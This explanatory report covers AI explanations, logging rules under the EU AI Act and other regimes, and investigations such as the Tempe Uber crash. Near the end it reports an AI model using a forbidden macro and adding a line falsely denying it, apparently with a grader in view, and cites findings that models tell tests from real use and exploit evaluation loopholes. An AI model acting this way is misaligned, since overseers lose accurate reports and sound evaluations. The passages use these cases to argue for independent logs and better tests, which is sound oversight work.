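Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make better decisions than they or the AI would make alone only when they let people verify the AI's answer. A pharmacist can check the calculation "70 × 2 / 2" against the prescription in seconds. A coloured patch on an X-ray is usually less useful, because the doctor still has to make the diagnosis again. But if the patch marks a suspected lesion, a radiologist can look at that spot, which may be why heat maps helped in Senoner and colleagues' study.

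*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations greatly helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants answered 72.5% correctly with these explanations, compared with 55.5% with explanations by experts and 48.5% when they saw only the AI's prediction. The reported rates imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so people with the model's explanations did better than if they had always followed its predictions. This fits Fok and Weld's account, because LSAT questions contain nearly everything needed to check an argument. Participants still corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong predictions.

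Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the response included clickable sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. Sources also increased reliance on right answers. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the experiment contradicted themselves, so developers cannot count on contradictions to reveal errors. Sources are also limited in practice because few people open them, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones only with suitable information from outside the model.

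### From one session to months of work

Most of these trials lasted a single session, and the AI made many errors. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews 50 cases a day, the doctor will meet an error about once every 20 working days. After weeks of correct advice, people may stop reading explanations. The mammogram experiment hints at this, since its first ten suggestions were always right, to build confidence in the system.

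With long experience, operators may also get better at catching errors by learning that a certain kind of explanation tends to come before a mistake. This could work even if the explanation is unfaithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks. But operators need to find out which decisions were wrong. Baer and colleagues' participants received feedback after every practice round, whereas a doctor may never hear that a discharged patient had a different disease.

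Spitzer and colleagues call for studies that follow doctors over time. A hospital could start by adding old cases in which the system's advice is known to be wrong to its staff's regular training, and recording how many of these errors staff catch in the first week and after six months. It would also need a group that receives the same advice without explanations, because staff may get better at spotting errors as they get to know the system.

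## Records and investigations of deployed systems

When the people using a system miss an error, investigators depend on records to work out what happened. Several sets of rules now require such records, and some also require explanations.

### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the article does not specify what each entry must contain, so "braked for pedestrian" could be enough. The Act generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, so if a fault is discovered a year later, the relevant logs may already have been deleted.

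Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must, "where applicable", describe features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system, and that they stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid.

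Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a patient could ask why a hospital's triage software had put them at the back of the queue.

None of the four articles sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. A lawyer could argue that a false explanation is not "meaningful", but the patient would first have to discover that it was false, which usually requires access to the model. The hospital might pass on the vendor's SHAP scores in good faith without knowing whether they reflect what the software did.

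As of December 2026, Articles 12 to 14 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared. It covers quality management, so developers still lack a harmonised standard for what a log should contain.

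Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is outside the postponed chapter. It appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended article on dates. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can use this right before then.

The postponed duties will also apply to existing products only gradually. A vendor that sells one unit of a scan reader before August 2028 can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting these duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

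Cars, aircraft and trains are largely exempt because they have their own safety laws, and the amendment moves machinery into the same group. Articles 12 to 14 will not, therefore, apply directly to the emergency braking system in the earlier example. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, and it must add matching requirements for machinery that apply by August 2028.

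### Recorders in cars and guidance for aircraft

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder in each car. The recorder logs when the system switched on or off, issued a takeover request to the driver or started an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it detected a collision. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to about one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running.

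This is enough to settle whether the person or the system was driving, which matters for liability. The regulation does not require the recorder to store how the system classified the objects around the car. Carmakers may keep such data anyway, but an investigator would depend on what the company chose to save.

EASA's 2024 concept paper for aviation goes further. It asks applicants to record the operational data needed to explain a system's behaviour afterwards. It also asks for explanations that suit the crew's task and arrive in time, a standard the Thales cockpit assistant sometimes missed in testing. EASA's guidance comes closest to requiring faithful explanations because its definition of explainability requires the information to be reliable. But an applicant might take "reliable" to mean only that the same situation always produces the same explanation, and the log entry about the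 pedestrian could meet that requirement.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Records | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that users can interpret, with details of any explanation features | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can interpret and override the output | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | Applies since August 2026, with unclear reach |
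| UN Regulation 157 | Records | In force |
| EASA concept paper | Records and reliable explanations | Guidance, not binding law |

### The last six seconds before the Tempe crash

A 2018 crash shows how much investigators can learn from records far more detailed than Regulation 157 requires. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US accident board, used the system's data to reconstruct what the software had registered at each moment.

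The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the system had already detected it) and a goal that depended on its label. For example, the system would normally expect a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

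| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
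| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the tracking history and treated the woman as a new object. She was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept losing the positions that would have shown this. Sometimes it kept a label long enough to build up a little history, but then applied the goal for a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The discarded history and the wrong goals both contributed to the error, and the log alone does not show whether correcting only one of them would have prevented it.

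At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The system gave the operator no warning during that second. When it ended, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

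The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a rate of change of 5 m/s³, so full braking took up to 1.4 seconds to build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later raised the rate-of-change limit to 20 m/s³. With the same maximum deceleration, that would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Anyone with the log and the braking rule can make these estimates because a person wrote the rule as explicit numbers.

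Records also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and had put her personal phone in her purse. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and records from a streaming service showed that her phone had been playing a television show. Video of her face showed her looking down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

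### Why the system never labelled her a pedestrian

The log records every change of label but not its cause. The report says in one passage that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and its designers had not allowed for jaywalking. Elsewhere, it says that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and could predict that they would cross if it tracked them consistently, but did not assign them the goal of crossing. The missing goal would help explain the path prediction, but not why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

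In its analysis, the NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system, which is true but would apply equally to any other misidentified object. The bicycle may have given the pedestrian an unusual outline, or the training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles. Investigators could have tested the first idea by removing the bicycle from the saved sensor data and rerunning the original software. This edit might make the data unnatural, as erasing pixels can do to an image, so running the software on a recording of someone crossing the same road without a bicycle would be a useful second test.

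Uber reran the crash data on newer software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that its September 2018 version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. This version kept the tracking history after a change of label and no longer held back braking. It also included other changes, so the test does not show which change corrected the label. Running the old software with one change at a time would have been more informative.

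The evidence about labels also came entirely from Uber, which provided a data summary and a playback of the sensor data. Uber's chief of staff and a Volvo director were members of the group that examined the automation. US accident investigations usually include the companies involved because they know their systems best. Volvo's control modules independently recorded the car's speed and movements, and the NTSB found that these records matched Uber's data. This makes tampering with the speeds unlikely, but no second system recorded the labels.

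### Preventing a repeat without a full explanation

The NTSB could nevertheless identify several changes that would make another crash less likely. Uber changed its software to include crossing away from a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals, to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to allow braking even if it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also stopped disabling Volvo's emergency braking during tests, which it had done because the radars might interfere with each other.

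Volvo simulated how its braking system would have performed with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. These tests show the value of a second safety system, but they do not explain why the first one failed.

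This is a strong argument for concentrating on records and backup systems. A backup that brakes for any obstacle can protect people from recognition errors that nobody understands or has even discovered. The NTSB made six recommendations after the crash, which dealt with safety assessments, applications for testing permits and Uber's management of risk. It did not ask in any of them for explanations of what the software perceived.

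The argument has limits, because a backup system can have the same weakness as the main one. If both learned from photographs in which hardly anyone pushed a bicycle, they might fail together, and engineers who counted on their independence would have overestimated the car's safety. To find a shared weakness, engineers would need to know what each system relies on or test both on the same unusual cases.

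Records also help only if somebody looks at them. A camera had recorded the operator looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier loop of the same route, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed such videos. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks. A reviewer could have noticed from the written design that the system assigned no goal to these people, without examining any neural network.

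### Two later investigations

In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis after reports that one had driven past a stopped school bus. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded other cases in which the taxis passed while the buses' warning signals were on. But video from outside a car cannot show whether the software missed the signals, or detected them and still decided that it could pass. Waymo's internal records could show which happened, as Uber's labels and predicted paths did for the Tempe crash.

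Waymo changed its software, but Austin's school district reported further violations afterwards, and the company issued a recall in December. The continued violations suggest that the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, or that the change did not cover every situation. An engineer could find out which by replaying the later cases on the software from before and after the change.

For language models that act as agents, the record usually includes the text they write and the tools they use. The record of one training session showed that Claude Mythos Preview had used a forbidden macro and added a line denying it. Whether the model meant to mislead anyone had to be inferred, mainly from descriptions of its activations that mentioned a grader.

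A less troubling possibility is that the model might have copied a standard statement of compliance from the instructions or lost track of what it had done. Investigators could repeat the task many times, with and without signs that someone would grade it. If the false line appeared mainly when grading seemed likely, that would support the more worrying interpretation, and the test wouldn't depend on reading activations correctly.

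The case also shows why an agent's own report should not be the only record. If a company had kept only the finished work with the false line, an auditor would have concluded that the model had followed the rules. Separate software should record each action in a log that the agent cannot edit. An investigator can then compare the agent's account with the log, as investigators in Tempe could compare the operator's account with the tablet data.

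### Explanations in safety arguments

Before a company puts a system into use, it may have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. Some researchers want the evidence to include explanations. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a way to do this within the existing safety standards of England's National Health Service (NHS).

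Those standards already require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the developer has dealt with it. Gigiu would add explanations at five stages, from the first search for hazards to monitoring after release. Developers would use SHAP, LIME or heat maps for most models, and attention maps or chain-of-thought summaries for language models. An independent researcher developed the framework, and no hospital has tested it.

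Gigiu gives the example of a simulated system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP scores suggest that the model relies too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The developers record as a hazard that the model may miss unusual cases, then add data and retrain it. The new SHAP scores look better balanced, and LIME explanations are consistent with medical reasoning. The developers include both in the safety case as evidence that the model is valid.

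Using SHAP scores to find a problem is much better justified than using them to confirm that it has gone. A false alarm takes the developers some time to check, but false reassurance may lead the hospital to put a dangerous model into use. Balanced scores do not show that the model now recognises unusual cases of sepsis. The developers could test this directly by collecting records of patients who had sepsis with a normal white blood cell count, and measuring how many the model finds before and after retraining.

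How much a sensible explanation should raise confidence depends on how often unsafe models also produce one. In terms of odds,

odds of safe after seeing it = odds of safe before × P(sensible explanation | safe) / P(sensible explanation | unsafe)

Suppose an assessor gives a model an 80% chance of being safe, and 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones produce sensible explanations. Seeing a sensible explanation raises the chance that the model is safe only to about 81%. The other 5% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones produce suspicious explanations, so seeing one lowers the chance to about 67%. With these numbers, a suspicious explanation is worth investigating, but a sensible one adds very little to the safety case.

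Nobody has measured these percentages for most medical systems, but heat maps performed weakly in the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, which is a reason to expect a small effect. A regulator could ask vendors to measure the percentages by building deliberately flawed versions of a model and checking how often the flawed versions' explanations look suspicious.

Gigiu acknowledges part of this problem, writing that the framework treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. Yet the same paper calls explanations core safety evidence and says that SHAP, LIME and attention maps make it possible to trace how a model reaches its outputs. The scores these methods produce do not trace the model's computation. The paper also recommends measuring how stable the explanations are. This would expose some bad ones, but a stable explanation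 can still omit the real cause.

Its advice on record-keeping is sounder. Developers would store each explanation with the exact version of the model and data that produced it, and for language models they would also keep the versions of prompts and safety rules. After an incident, investigators could then recreate the explanation and test it, which they could not do if the safety case contained only a heat map image.

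The EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN project took a different approach for cars, trains and spacecraft. CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, a project description in the EU's research database, states that its aims included explaining why systems based on deep learning meet functional safety requirements and whether a prediction can be trusted. The project also planned design patterns for different levels of risk and reviews by certification experts.

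A monitor can warn that a camera image differs from the training data without showing why the network produced a particular output or which pixels it used. In Tempe, a monitor could have counted how often the label for one object changed, and slowed the car when the count became too high. This would not have explained the changes, but it could have given the car and the operator more time. Engineers would have to measure how often such a monitor slows the car unnecessarily, since Uber had held back braking because it feared false alarms.

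A safety case can rely less on explanations if its tests are good, but tests of general-purpose AI are becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer can't make up for this with the model's own explanations, because a model that behaves differently in a test may also explain itself differently there. Comparing logs from real use with test results would show whether the model behaves differently, although for some failures that comparison would come only after someone had been harmed.
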